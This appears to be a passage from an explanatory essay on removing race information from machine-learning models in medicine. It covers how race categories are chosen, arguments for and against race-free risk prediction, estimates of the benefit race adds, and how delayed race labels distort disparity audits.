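A developer could instead derive the list from the data by starting with the most detailed labels available and merging groups that have the same mean. In theory this loses nothing, because such groups add no separate direction. But the means of small groups are too noisy to show that they are the same. If the developer merges groups whenever a test finds no clear difference, the smallest groups will tend to be merged first, even if their means differ. Groups with the same mean in Boston may also have different means elsewhere.

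Another option is to choose categories based on the harm in question. Movva and colleagues cite sociologists who want race categories to capture observed inequalities in income, housing and health. If a model works badly on dark skin, skin tone may be a better label than race, and some face datasets already record physical traits instead of racial categories. This approach ties erasure to a specific problem, but it covers only harms that someone has already noticed and measured. It also can't replace race where people are treated differently because of the race others assign to them.

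### Whether to erase race at all

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of risk predictions harms patients of all races. A doctor who knows a patient's race can ignore it, so the best decisions made with race are on average at least as good as the best decisions made without it. They are better if knowing race changes the best treatment for some patients. The argument depends on the risk estimates being accurate and on doctors aiming only at their patients' well-being.

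Critics doubt that these assumptions hold. Manski quotes Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, who warn that many race-adjusted algorithms may direct more attention or resources to white patients. He replies that this charge is unfounded if doctors' only aim is their patients' well-being. He concedes that algorithms can be biased, but quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues, who most often trace the bias to what an algorithm predicts, such as a biased proxy for the intended target. In their view, such an algorithm stays biased whether or not it uses race. But developers often have only biased records to train on. In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, models trained on notes without explicit mentions of race still reproduced existing biases in treatment decisions. This gives developers a reason to remove implicit signals of race too.

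In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated the benefit of using race to predict the risk of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They took established risk models that use race and averaged race out of the predictions. The new predictions were clearly wrong for some groups; for example, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people. Yet at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation either way, because few are close to the threshold for treatment or screening. Those who are close gain little from a different decision, since the expected benefits and drawbacks nearly balance there.

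Using race added more benefit when treatment was scarce. Coots and colleagues counted appropriate treatment of one person with the disease as one unit of benefit, before subtracting costs. For heart disease, using race added 2 units per 10,000 people at the normal threshold. If only the riskiest quarter could get statins, using race added about 80 units per 10,000 for Black patients, on top of the roughly 533 units achieved without it. *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a similar result for cancer, where a risk calculator without race flagged fewer Black participants as high-risk.

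Erasure can reduce task performance more than these comparisons suggest. A model that omits race can still use everything correlated with it, whereas linear erasure removes every difference in group averages that a linear classifier could use. The possible loss also grows with the number of categories. Movva and colleagues cite research finding that diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. An eraser fitted to "Asian" can leave that difference, but one fitted to the detailed groups forces every linear diabetes score to have the same average in both groups. Task-conditional erasure would keep the difference but remove more dimensions.

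A hospital that erases race from a model's representations can still check for disparities if it keeps the race labels in a separate file and uses them to compare the model's error rates between groups. But staff who believe the model no longer contains race may see less reason to collect the labels. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such comparisons depend on them. In records of more than 5 million US patients, many race labels arrived late, and how often this happened varied by race. For individual practices, these delays alone often distorted estimates of how common a condition was by 10 percentage points or more. Guessing the missing labels from names and addresses did little to correct the errors.
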